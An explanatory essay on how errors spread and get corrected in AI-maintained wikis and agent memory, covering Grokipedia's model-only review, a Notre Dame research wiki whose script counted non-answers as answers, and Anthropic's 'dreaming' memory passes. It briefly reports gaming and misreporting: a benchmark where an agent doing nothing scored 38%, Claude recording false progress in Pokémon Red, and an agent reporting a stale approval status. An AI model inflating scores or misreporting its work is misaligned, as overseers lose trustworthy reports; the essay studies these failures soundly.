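Other AI systems now use Grokipedia as a source. DiResta and Robertson cite a March 2026 analysis by Ahrefs, a company that studies search traffic. Ahrefs counted about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI answers, mostly in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had about 25 million, or 70 times as many. The count doesn't show how often the cited passages were wrong. In January 2026, The Verge reported that several chatbots used Grokipedia for obscure or highly specific questions, where users are least likely to notice a mistake.

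When Grok approves a correction to a Grokipedia page, copies of the error elsewhere do not change. A chatbot that repeated the error may give the right answer to the next person who asks, but the first person may have already put the wrong answer in a report or a company wiki. An agent may have saved it to memory, and a developer may have collected the uncorrected page as training data for another model. Grokipedia has no list of who holds these copies.

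A copied error can also make the original harder to correct. If a chatbot repeats the accusation against Savage and a small news site publishes it, Grok may later find the news site when searching for evidence and treat it as independent support. A false claim that has spread widely can appear to meet the standard in Grok's first decision, "corroboration from multiple independent references". Savage doesn't report that this happened to him. English Wikipedia's editors have ruled out Grokipedia as a source, partly because of circular sourcing, which keeps Wikipedia from citing Grokipedia's errors and then being used as evidence for them.

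In Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia and the risks of invented knowledge*, Yasseri warns that "fluency is easily mistaken for reliability". A citation may make this worse, because a link to an encyclopedia gives users some reason to think that someone has checked the answer.

### Can a model be the only reviewer?

The best argument for having a model approve edits is the volume of material. Reading the four million articles that Grok added around the new year, at ten minutes each, would take more than 660,000 hours, or about 350 years of full-time work. A model can also answer a reader within minutes, at any hour, and apply the same written policy to every page. DiResta and Robertson criticize how xAI runs the site but acknowledge that many of its articles are thorough and well structured. Adair thinks Wikipedia's editors could learn from Grok's ability to find details in obscure parts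 of the internet.

The argument is weaker for corrections than for articles. At ten minutes each, the 225,496 suggestions in DiResta and Robertson's sample would have occupied about 40 full-time reviewers for the six months before the freeze. But Grok's automated systems submitted 57.8% of them, and about 17 reviewers could have handled the rest, or fewer if they had looked only at rejected complaints about living people. The whole site would need more reviewers, but a company that can produce six million articles could probably afford to have people review appeals in the worst cases.

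Consistency is an advantage of model review only if the model is actually consistent. The two decisions about Savage's blog post are a reason for doubt, but they concerned different requests, so they aren't a clean test. xAI could test Grok's consistency by running past suggestions through it several times, with small changes in wording, and publishing how often the verdict changed.

Critics object that Grok has the same faults as a reviewer that it has as a writer, and that even different models make overlapping errors. Mantzarlis told Columbia Journalism Review that Grok alone is "not obviously something that I would trust" with fact-checking. Grok's rejections of its own suggestions only partly answer this objection, because a model can reject many proposals as trivial and still accept false ones that match its own errors.

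They also object that outsiders can't inspect how Grok decides. 404 Media's *Grokipedia is the antithesis of everything that makes Wikipedia good* calls the site a "single black box LLM's version of an encyclopedia". That is a slight overstatement, since Grok publishes reasons for its decisions and Belmont used them to improve the second request. But a stated reason is weak evidence of what a model checked. Alharbi's reviewers, for example, described figures they had never received. Ryan McGrady, a researcher at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, adds that outsiders don't know how much Musk can influence the decisions. On Wikipedia, readers can see every edit and argue with the person who made it.

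Outsiders could still test Grok's decisions by drawing 300 approved and 300 rejected suggestions at random and judging each one against its sources without knowing Grok's verdict. This would give separate error rates for approvals and rejections. They would have to use the decisions that the Tow Center recorded up to January, because the site's own log now lists some accepted edits as rejected.

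## A Notre Dame research wiki: re-checking old results from saved records

Outsiders can't fully re-check Grok's decisions because xAI publishes only part of the record. By contrast, when two researchers at the University of Notre Dame found two wrong results in their own wiki in May 2026, they could correct them without repeating the experiments because they had saved the model's reply to every question.

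*Beyond Memory*, by Priscila Saboia Moreira and Christopher Sweet, presents a template for wikis of the kind Karpathy proposed. Its Case B concerns a web scraper that used a language model to read a manufacturer's web pages and try to answer a fixed list of 20 questions. The researchers wanted to know whether such a list could replace an ontology, a formal scheme of categories and relations. They and their coding agents recorded the experiments in a shared wiki.

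### From one odd answer to two wrong totals

The paper calls the researchers R1 and R2. R2 added a demonstration version of the scraper and filed it in the wiki as Experiment 11. The next day, R1 tested it on three entities with known correct answers. For one of them, the model had given "Prior knowledge" as the source of its answers. When it couldn't find the evidence on the page, it was filling gaps from its training data, which defeated the purpose of the project.

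R1 described the failure on the page for Experiment 11, linked it to earlier experiments, and asked whether their results were also wrong. Experiments 7 and 8 had each tested one manufacturer and reported answers to all 20 questions. Both had a different fault. The script that counted answered questions accepted any reply, including "not visible on this page", so a model that reported finding nothing scored as well as one that had found the answer.

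R1 searched the saved replies for phrases of this kind and removed the matches from the count. After correcting the scraper, R1 ran both experiments again. The whole sequence took three days.

| Experiment | Original record | Saved replies, without non-answers | New run after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, first manufacturer | 20 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| 8, second manufacturer | 20 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

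Public benchmarks can have similar faults. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) examined τ-bench, which includes airline tasks that an agent should recognise as impossible. The benchmark counted an empty reply to one of these tasks as a success, so an agent that did nothing scored 38%, higher than one based on GPT-4o.

A phrase filter is a crude audit tool because it misses non-answers with unexpected wording and may reject a reply that calls one detail "not visible" but still answers the question. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests how models respond to questions about things that don't exist, uses a model to recognise non-answers because their wording is varied and ambiguous. R1 had only 40 replies, so a person could have read them all in about an hour, but the paper doesn't report that anyone did.

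The filter also can't reliably detect the problem that prompted the audit. If the model answered from its training data and the reply didn't mention this, it would contain no suspicious phrase. Some of the remaining 14 and 12 answers, which the paper calls "evidence-based", may therefore not have come from the web pages.

### Why the scraper stopped too early

The increase to 18 came from new runs, not from re-counting the old replies. These runs found more answers because the faulty count had also affected how long the scraper searched.

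The scraper stopped exploring a site when new pages no longer raised its count of answered questions. Suppose the first page answers 12 of 20 questions, and the model replies "not visible on this page" to the other eight. The faulty script counts those eight replies as answers, for a total of 20. No later page can raise that total, so the scraper stops. With the correct count of 12, it would continue to other pages to look for the missing eight answers.

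R1 therefore added the filter at four points in the pipeline: merging answers, testing for a plateau, counting the remaining work, and cleaning up answers before a deeper search. If R1 had corrected only the reported total, the scraper would still have stopped too early. On the site the scraper explored most deeply, the number of distinct concepts it extracted rose from 16 to 54.

Re-scoring can correct the record of an old run, but it can't show what the scraper would have found if it had continued, which is why R1 needed the new runs. The new runs also relied on a filter, so non-answers that got past it in the audit could have got past it again. A real answer can also be wrong, and the paper gives no accuracy figure for the 18 answers in either experiment.

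Saboia Moreira and Sweet treat the equal scores as evidence that one list of questions works for different manufacturers. The evidence is weak because it covers only two manufacturers and 20 questions. If the questions were a random sample, the Wilson interval for 18 out of 20 would run from 70% to 97%, so the tie doesn't show that the scraper works equally well on both sites.

### What a record needs to contain

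R1 needed the text of each reply to recheck the results. If the wiki had held only the totals, R1 would have had to repeat the experiments on websites that might have changed. A mark of "answered" beside each question would not have helped either, because the faulty script produced those marks. To check whether an answer was right, an auditor would also need the web page as the scraper had read it.

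Records of individual items have also revealed other errors that totals hid. *ReuScope* (2026) re-scored the saved predictions of 25 entries in a competition to classify medical images. Twenty-four matched the organizers' results. The other had a reported balanced accuracy of 0.899, but its saved predictions scored 0.100. The mismatch doesn't show whether the file or the reported score was wrong, but the organizers can use it to identify which entry to check.

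*Every Eval Ever* (2026) compared official benchmark records with new runs of the same models. On one reasoning test, the official replies from the Pythia models were empty and scored zero, while the new runs produced text and scored low but above zero. A reader who saw only the zeros would have concluded that the models had tried and failed.

Saved logs also help when the auditor is a model. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) had a model look for methodological flaws in research carried out by AI systems. Its verdicts were 51% accurate, close to chance, when it had only the finished paper, and 74% accurate when it also had the logs and code.

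A record should also identify the version of the scoring rules. *RxScribe Bench* (2026), a test of how well models read prescriptions, stores the version with every result and never combines results from different versions. In Case B, a version field would have let R1 list every experiment that used the faulty count. The paper gives audited figures only for Experiments 7 and 8.

### Audits that start with an alarm

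NELL's researchers sampled beliefs at random, but R1 began in response to an alarm. In the two suspect experiments, 14 of the 40 answers were non-answers. Because the audit was targeted, this result is weak evidence about the rest of the wiki.

The method depends on someone noticing the first sign of trouble. R1 was lucky that the model listed "Prior knowledge" as its source. If it had cited the company's home page, R1 would have had less reason to examine the earlier results. The test was also small enough to miss such a sign easily. If one entity in ten produces one, a test on three entities has only a 27% chance of showing it.

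LangChain, a company that makes tools for AI agents, describes a wiki that stores factual claims about software with the code that supports them. When the code changes, the system can identify the pages that may need checking. A similar link between results and the counting script could have prompted a re-count of every affected experiment once R1 changed the script. The link would not have revealed the original fault, because the script had been wrong from the start.

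### Which safeguards could have caught it

The Notre Dame template includes a checklist for agents to complete before each commit. It covers links, page structure, the index and log, and honest reporting of negative results. Numbers must come from real script output rather than estimates and be labeled with the data they cover.

Each log entry starts with an author line that names the person and the agent, such as "A. Smith via claude-code". The person's name comes from the Git settings, so the agent doesn't have to supply it. Each entry also gets its own commit, so Git shows who added it and when.

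| Safeguard | Could it have caught the false 20 of 20? | How it helps afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist before each commit | Only if the agent or a person read the replies behind the total | Gives the team a place to add that check |
| Numbers need real script output | No, because a real script produced the 20 | Points the investigator to the script |
| Author line | No | Shows whom to ask and which agent wrote the entry |
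| One commit per log entry | No | Shows when the claim entered the log |

Saboia Moreira and Sweet present the rule about numbers as the safeguard against this kind of failure. The rule should stop an agent from making up a result, but here the agent could have followed it and still filed 20 out of 20. The team built the template alongside the scraper, and the paper doesn't make clear whether the checklist existed when they filed Experiments 7 and 8.

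A more useful rule would have required someone to read five randomly chosen answers behind each total, which would have taken a few minutes. Experiment 7 had six non-answers among its 20, so a random five would have had an 87% chance of including at least one. In Experiment 8, which had eight non-answers, the chance would have been 95%.

As the paper describes them, none of the four safeguards requires anyone to save the replies. A plain folder of saved replies would probably have allowed the same re-count, although R1 might have taken longer to find the affected pages. Saboia Moreira and Sweet acknowledge that they didn't compare the template with plain Git or other alternatives. Their evidence comes from two people working in one private repository, so outsiders can't inspect the replies or estimate how often the safeguards work.

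### Keeping or replacing a wrong claim

The wiki still contains the original claims of 20 out of 20, alongside the audit and the new results. Saboia Moreira and Sweet argue that researchers repeat old mistakes because publications usually leave out failed attempts, so a new claim should stand beside the one it corrects. By contrast, they describe *LLM Wiki v2* (rohitg00, 2026) as overwriting old claims.

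The two approaches are closer than that description suggests, because both keep the history. In a copy of *LLM Wiki v2* from April 2026, the developer rohitg00 calls for the "old version preserved but marked stale", but emphasizes steering readers to the current version more.

The difference matters most to an agent that reads only one page, such as one that opens the Experiment 7 page to find out how many questions the scraper answered.

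| What the page contains | What the agent is likely to report |
|---|---|
| 20 of 20, with the correction on another page | 20, which is wrong |
| 20 of 20, with a link to the correction | 20, or that the figure is in doubt |
| Only 18 of 20 | 18, but it can't explain why an older report gives 20 |
| 18 of 20 first, then the old figure marked as wrong, with the date and reason | 18, and it can explain the change |

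The last version is the best choice if the agent sees and understands the label. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured how much labels can help, using 468 facts that had changed over time, such as which team an athlete plays for. It compared two retrieval methods that ranked the same statement first for every question, nearly always the current one. One method also returned the older versions. When the statements had no dates, Qwen2.5 14B answered 98.3% of questions correctly without the older versions and 32.7% with them. The larger GLM-4.6 answered 97.9% correctly without them and 68.4% with them. Showing the year of each statement closed the gap for Qwen and reduced it to 1.5 points for GLM.

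Those old statements had once been true, unlike the 20 of 20. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) tested five models on real corrections to 59 errors in European Union laws. The models saw the wrong and corrected passages side by side and had to choose which one applied. Without labels, they chose the corrected passage 53% of the time. With dates and a label identifying the correction, the four larger models chose it 99 to 100% of the time, and the smallest 65%. This was an easy test because the prompt asked directly which version applied, and an agent using a wiki may not check that.

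The agent also has to see the label. Murshed found that the memory system Graphiti marked outdated facts as invalid, but its default search did not use the marks. On a sample of 150 facts, a model answering from the search results was right 59% of the time, compared with 89% when the search put valid facts first. An agent could similarly miss a "stale" tag at the top of a wiki page if a search returned only the sentence with the old number. Putting the label in that sentence is safer.

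A long account of every revision can also confuse a model. In Murshed's tests, the memory system LangMem combined old and new values into chronologies when GLM-4.6 managed its store. A model using those notes answered 61% of questions correctly, compared with 83% when the smaller Qwen model managed the store. The two stores may have differed in other ways, but the result is a reason to keep the full history on a separate page.

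Murshed also tested ERASE, a method in which a model edits or deletes old facts when a new one arrives. When Qwen2.5 14B made these decisions, it sometimes deleted facts about people or organisations that the new statement didn't mention. For 13% of the facts, no version remained in the search results. An operator who lets a model replace claims therefore needs a version history to recover lost ones.

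The correction should also state which conclusions still hold. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, had ten models choose a candidate who had priority, then withdrew the priority and asked again. The models were correct 93.1% of the time when the right choice changed, but only 46.7% of the time when the same candidate was still the right choice because they had the highest score. Telling the models to review the remaining evidence improved the lower figure only modestly.

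An agent that reads only "the 20 of 20 result was wrong" might likewise discard everything the experiment found. A better correction for Experiment 7 would be: "The scraper answered 18 of 20 questions in the new run. The earlier figure of 20 was wrong because the script counted 'not visible on this page' as an answer. The new runs still support using the same questions for both manufacturers."

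## Anthropic's agent memory: correcting notes against the original logs

At Notre Dame, R1 went back to the saved replies because one answer looked odd. Anthropic has its model, Claude, compare notes with saved records between working sessions, whether or not anyone has noticed a problem, and calls this process dreaming. Anthropic published its experiments on agent memory on November 6, 2026. *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes them in detail.

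### Four layers and a pass between sessions

Agent memory here means what Claude learns from its work and keeps between sessions. 박정환's *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), a Korean summary of the research, describes its four layers.

| Layer | What it holds | Which sessions an error reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Session logs | Requests, and what the agent saw and did | Those that search the logs and find it |
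| Notes | Observations, rules and plans that the agent chose to keep | Those that open the note |
| Wiki | Linked pages that bring together what the agent knows about a topic | Those that open the page |
| Text loaded at the start | A short summary or index | All of them |

Dreaming can change every layer except the logs, which serve as the source of truth. Anthropic announced the feature as a research preview in May 2026 in *New in Claude Managed Agents*, which describes it as a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and stored memories. Operators can let it update the memory automatically or review the changes first. According to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*, each pass reads the existing memory and, optionally, up to 100 past sessions. It then writes a new memory and leaves the old one unchanged, so an operator can compare the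 two and revert.

This makes dreaming a periodic audit, but only if the pass includes the right logs. Without logs, it can only compare notes with each other, as a lint does. Because of the 100-session limit, a single weekly pass would also leave out more than half the logs of an agent that runs 30 sessions a day, or 210 a week.

### The building on the wrong side of the mountain

Anthropic tested dreaming on an error that Claude had made while playing the video game *Pokémon Red*, where it had a folder for its notes. To reach Cerulean City, the player has to go through Mt. Moon, a cave with a western entrance and an eastern exit. A player who drops off a one-way ledge near the entrance lands back on the road they came by and can't climb up again. Claude used a nearby Pokémon Center, a building where players heal their team, as a landmark.

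The Center is on the west side of Mt. Moon, but Claude wrote down that it was on the east side. When Claude left the building, it therefore concluded that it had already passed the mountain, and recorded that too. A few steps later, it dropped off the ledge. Its navigation tool didn't show the drop, so Claude decided that it had walked too far west and had been on the correct side all along.

Claude ended up back on the earlier road three times. After the third, it wrote that it should stop instead of going in circles, but an automatic reply told it to continue. Claude retreated to Pewter City, the town before the mountain, and never reached Cerulean City.

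Each fall was evidence against the note, but Claude interpreted the falls to fit it. Claude had also relied on the wrong note to write a second false one, which said that Mt. Moon was finished. Correcting only the Center's location would have left that false statement about Claude's progress in place.

The researchers then ran a dreaming pass on the folder with the wrong location. Claude compared the notes with the session logs, found the error and rewrote the notes. In a run with the corrected notes, it walked straight back to Mt. Moon and eventually reached Cerulean City.

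### How much one comparison can show

The two runs show that a dreaming pass can find and correct an error of this kind, but not how often it does. Even if the correction made no difference and Claude had an even chance of reaching Cerulean City in any run, the corrected run would succeed and the uncorrected one fail in a quarter of pairs of runs.

The sequence of events is better evidence than the final result, because Claude relied on the wrong location just before falling. More runs would still help. If four of the eight runs had succeeded at random, they would have been the four with corrected notes only once in 70 times.

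A pass can also change several notes at once, so a cleaner experiment would add a third set of runs in which someone corrected only the Center's location. Researchers could plant wrong notes that the logs contradict and measure what share the pass catches. They would also have to count how many correct notes the pass made wrong, since the same model that misread the map could misread the log.

Anthropic also reports that Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, saw task completion rates rise about sixfold in tests with dreaming. The rate must have started below about 17%, since it can't exceed 100%. The agents remembered ways around problems with file types and tools, which may explain much of the gain, so the increase doesn't measure how accurate their notes were.

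### Notes that are easier to check

Another experiment examined how Claude models decide what to write down. In a task from Continual Learning Bench, a test of how agents use memory, Claude answered a series of questions by querying a database. After answering each question, it received the correct answer and could write a note. Each question began in a new session, and only the notes carried over.

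Sonnet 4.6 left scattered files of untested guesses. Opus 4.7 combined its notes into one document and began marking which facts it had checked. Most of Opus 5's entries contained a rule and how the model knew it was right, along with earlier answers and warnings. An auditor reading such an entry knows what to look for in the log. With memory, the newer Opus 5.5's average score rose from 0.655 to 0.838.

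Instructions had mixed effects. Telling Sonnet 4.6 to read its notes first and test its guesses nearly doubled its score, but telling Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 to record only failures removed most of the benefit they got from memory. The task was unusually favourable to learning because Claude received the correct answer every time, whereas an agent doing ordinary office work may never find out that its answer was wrong.

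The more a model writes, the more there is to audit. After about 10,000 steps of *Pokémon Red*, the much older Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files in 225 folders and won one badge, the game's measure of progress, while Fable 5 had ten files and four badges. InternetUA's *Аналіз минулого досвіду. Anthropic навчила Claude бачити сни та виправляти власні помилки* (2026) puts Sonnet's memory at about 978,000 characters, more than 22 times as long as Fable's 43,400.

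Fable 5 kept plans and strategies in its notes and left out anything the game displayed, such as the player's money and position. Those details go out of date quickly, so reading them from the screen is safer than trusting a copy. Sonnet 3.7 spent more and more of its time on its notes. At one point it created six files and deleted nine over 17 steps without making a move in the game. However, Fable 5 is a far stronger model, so its better notes may explain only part of its lead.

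### A wiki built from 350,000 files

Dreaming can also build new pages. Anthropic used about 350,000 internal files, totaling about 420 million tokens, from Stainless, a software company it had bought in May. Over 128 sessions, agents running Opus 5 explored the files, wrote and corrected linked pages, merged duplicates, and checked claims against the originals. Each session continued from the previous one, and the agents coordinated through a shared log.

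The researchers wrote 25 questions about the files and scored the answers by the share of criteria they met.

| What Claude could use | Criteria met |
|---|---|
| Wiki after 2 sessions | 13% |
| Wiki after 128 sessions | 48% |
| Search of the original files | 53% |
| Search and an early version of the wiki | 54% |
| Search and the best version of the wiki | 61% |

The wiki improved greatly, but after 128 sessions the wiki alone still did no better than searching the original files. A company that kept the wiki but made those files unsearchable would lose 13 points compared with using both.

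Much of the difference probably comes from what the wiki left out. To cover all 420 million tokens, each session would have had to read about 3.3 million on average and decide what to keep. The writers also couldn't anticipate every question people would ask. Search lets an agent find details the wiki omits, and the wiki can direct the agent to documents it wouldn't have thought to search for.

With only 25 questions, the smaller differences are uncertain, though the rise from 13% to 48% is much harder to attribute to chance. If scores on individual questions had a standard deviation of 30 points, the margin of error for one average would be about 12 points. Testing each method on the same questions makes the comparison more precise, but the 5-point gap between search and the wiki could still easily be due to chance.

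As in Tencent's tests, better answers don't show that the pages became more accurate. Measuring accuracy would require auditing the wiki against the files, which is another reason to keep the files available.

Adding the wiki to search saved about 20,000 tokens per question, but building it also used tokens. If each of the 128 sessions used 500,000 tokens, the wiki would have to answer 3,200 questions to save the 64 million tokens spent building it. It could be worth building for fewer questions because scores were also higher.

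Smaller experiments on documents about company mergers suggest that a wiki helps when questions require information from several files. On 24 questions, more than half of which were of this kind, Claude met 87% of the criteria with the wiki and 73% with search alone. On another task, where a search could usually find the answer in one file, the wiki brought no clear gain. In a third case, Claude turned ten documents totalling 115 kilobytes into a wiki of 68 pages and 203 kilobytes, so an auditor would have had less to read in the originals.

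### Facts lost from a shared table

Checking each claim would miss the kind of omissions that occurred in a simulated company acquisition. Several agents read a set of contracts and entered the terms in one shared table, which Claude later used to write a legal brief. The agents overwrote each other's work, and the table contained poor summaries of the contracts and was missing terms. The brief covered only 41 of the 57 facts (72%) on the marking list.

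Suppose two agents open a table with ten rows. The first adds row 11 and saves. The second, which still has the ten-row version, adds its own row and saves, which overwrites the first agent's row. Every remaining row may be correct, so to find the missing one, the auditor has to start from the contracts and check for gaps in the table, as with any omission.

Anthropic had Claude review the failures, change the instructions for building the wiki, and rebuild it. In the new version, each contract had its own page, written by a single agent that quoted the terms word for word. The brief then covered more of the facts.

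Having one writer per page prevents agents from overwriting each other. Quotations prevent bad summaries and let code compare the text with the contract. The new instructions also told the agents that contract terms mattered, which the first version didn't. Because all these changes were made at once, the experiment can't show how much each one helped. The brief also covered the same task that had guided the changes, so the gain could be smaller on other contracts.

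Separate pages make it harder to compare contracts, such as when listing all those a customer can cancel after a merger. A program could build a comparison table from the finished pages. The agents would then have no shared table to overwrite, and anyone who found a mistake could correct the contract's page and run the program again.

If several agents have to edit the same page, software can check the page's version before saving an edit. Unofficial course notes from AI Learning describe this method for Claude's memory. An agent that read version 7 can save only if version 7 is still current. If another agent has saved version 8, the save fails, and the first agent has to read the new version and try again. This keeps an agent from accidentally overwriting changes it hasn't read, but the agent can still delete a correct row when it rewrites the page.

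### A wrong note in every session

Because some text is loaded at the start of a session, Claude doesn't have to search for important information or even know that it exists. But 机器之心 points out that a wrong note in that text reaches every session. Tencent's periodic repair also leaves flagged errors in place for a while, but an agent sees them only if it opens the page.

The earlier formula for dwell time shows the difference. Suppose an agent runs 40 sessions a day, and each dreaming pass corrects 80% of the wrong notes still in the memory. With one pass a day, a wrong note stays for 0.75 days on average. If the note is in the text loaded at the start of every session, it reaches about 30 sessions. If it is in a file that only 5% of sessions open, it reaches between one and two. With a weekly pass, the averages rise to 210 sessions for the loaded text and about ten for the file.

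This layer is best kept short because it takes up space in every session and, according to Claude Code's documentation, the model follows long instruction files less reliably. Claude Code therefore loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its main memory file, which serves as an index to the rest. A person could check 200 lines against their sources in an afternoon, at about a minute per line.

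### When old notes are worse than none

Some notes are correct when the agent writes them but become wrong later. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) simulated an agent that had to choose the right tool for each task, using records of what had worked before. Partway through, the correct choice changed without warning. Each version of the experiment had 160 tasks and ran 50 times. In the second version, the program carried out its choices on real data files.

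| Memory | Tasks solved after the change | The same, with real files |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps every record | 21.0% | 20.3% |
| Replaces a record after a new success | 21.0% | 20.3% |
| None | 30.9% | 29.8% |
| TEPA, which withdraws contradicted records | 95.0% | 95.0% |

Bronsdon (2026), in *The State of Agent Memory*, a newsletter sponsored by a company that sells agent memory, cites the first column as the scores of agents with and without memory. But both experiments used fixed programs to make the choices, with no language model involved, so that differences in the results came from the memory. The figures show that a system can do worse with old records than with none, but they don't measure how often this happens to a model such as Claude.

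The program in the second row handled change poorly, even though it could replace old records, because it replaced a record only after a new success. As long as it kept following the old record, it kept failing and had nothing new to save.

Zhou and colleagues give a condition for when memory does more harm than good. If the system retrieves an outdated record with probability s, and the agent follows it with probability f, memory is harmful overall when

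s × f > b

where b is the benefit of the records that are still correct. Suppose the system retrieves an outdated record for 80% of tasks and the agent follows it half the time. That costs 40 percentage points. If the correct records add only 25 points, the agent would do better with no memory. A model that recognises old records and ignores them has a lower f, and *StaleBench* found that simply showing the year of each statement could make a large difference.

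The paper also reports a test of a language model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, on questions about facts that had changed. The model answered 58.3% correctly when the memory kept every fact, and 89.0% when the memory kept only the latest version of each or used TEPA. The test didn't include a model without memory, so it can't confirm that keeping every fact was worse than having no memory.

Another simulation, in which user preferences changed, is harder to interpret. After the preferences reversed, the system that kept every record succeeded in 13.8% of tasks, compared with 83.7% for a system with no memory and 87.2% for TEPA. But the paper gives overall scores of 91.0% for TEPA and 83.7% for no memory, a gap of 7.3 points, while also reporting the difference as only 0.2 points.

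TEPA stores each record under a key that identifies its subject, such as a type of task. When recent results repeatedly contradict a record, the system archives it so that people can still inspect it but the agent no longer retrieves it. It can do this after three results on the same subject. Claude also dropped off the ledge three times, but it never connected the falls with its note about the Pokémon Center. An automatic rule would have helped only if something had made that connection. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that keys are harder to assign when the conflict between two memories is only implied.

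### What a log can't settle

A session log contains both what the agent observed and what it said about those observations. In the Pokémon log, Claude's statement that it had passed Mt. Moon would appear alongside the screens that contradicted it. If a checker treated both as equally good evidence, it could use Claude's original mistake to confirm a false note. The checker should give more weight to the screens and recorded positions.

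The observations can also be wrong. WorkOS describes another Pokémon agent that spent 1,000 turns in a bedroom, pressing a button to dismiss text that wasn't there. Its software checked a location in the game's memory to tell whether a text box was open, but that location held part of the background image. A note that a text box was open would have matched the software's reading on every turn. The developer, Douglas, said, "I fixed it by recording everything and reading it back". Even with a full record, someone had to find out what that memory location held.

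A log also doesn't show why something happened. After seven failed attempts to catch a Magikarp, usually one of the easiest creatures to catch, Fable 5 changed the timing of its button presses and succeeded. It then saved a rule to change the timing after three or more failures. The log supports the sequence of events, but not that the timing made the difference. If each attempt had a one-in-three chance of success, the next one might well have succeeded without the change. To test the rule, Claude would have to compare many attempts with and without the change.

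A log also can't show what happened outside the agent's sessions. Bronsdon's agent reported that a supplier was still waiting for approval, a week after Bronsdon had given it. If that happened in another system that the agent never opened, the note would match the log, and a dreaming pass would leave the note alone. To find the error, the pass would have to check the other system.

If a note describes how a function works, an auditor should check it against the current code, because the log may describe code that someone has since replaced. theahura (2026), whose company had built a product around saved sessions, found in *Agentics* that searching old logs did not improve agents' performance on programming tasks when they already had other information about the project. Automatically mining the logs for lessons helped little unless a person took part. These findings concern how well agents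 completed their tasks, not whether logs help to correct wrong notes.
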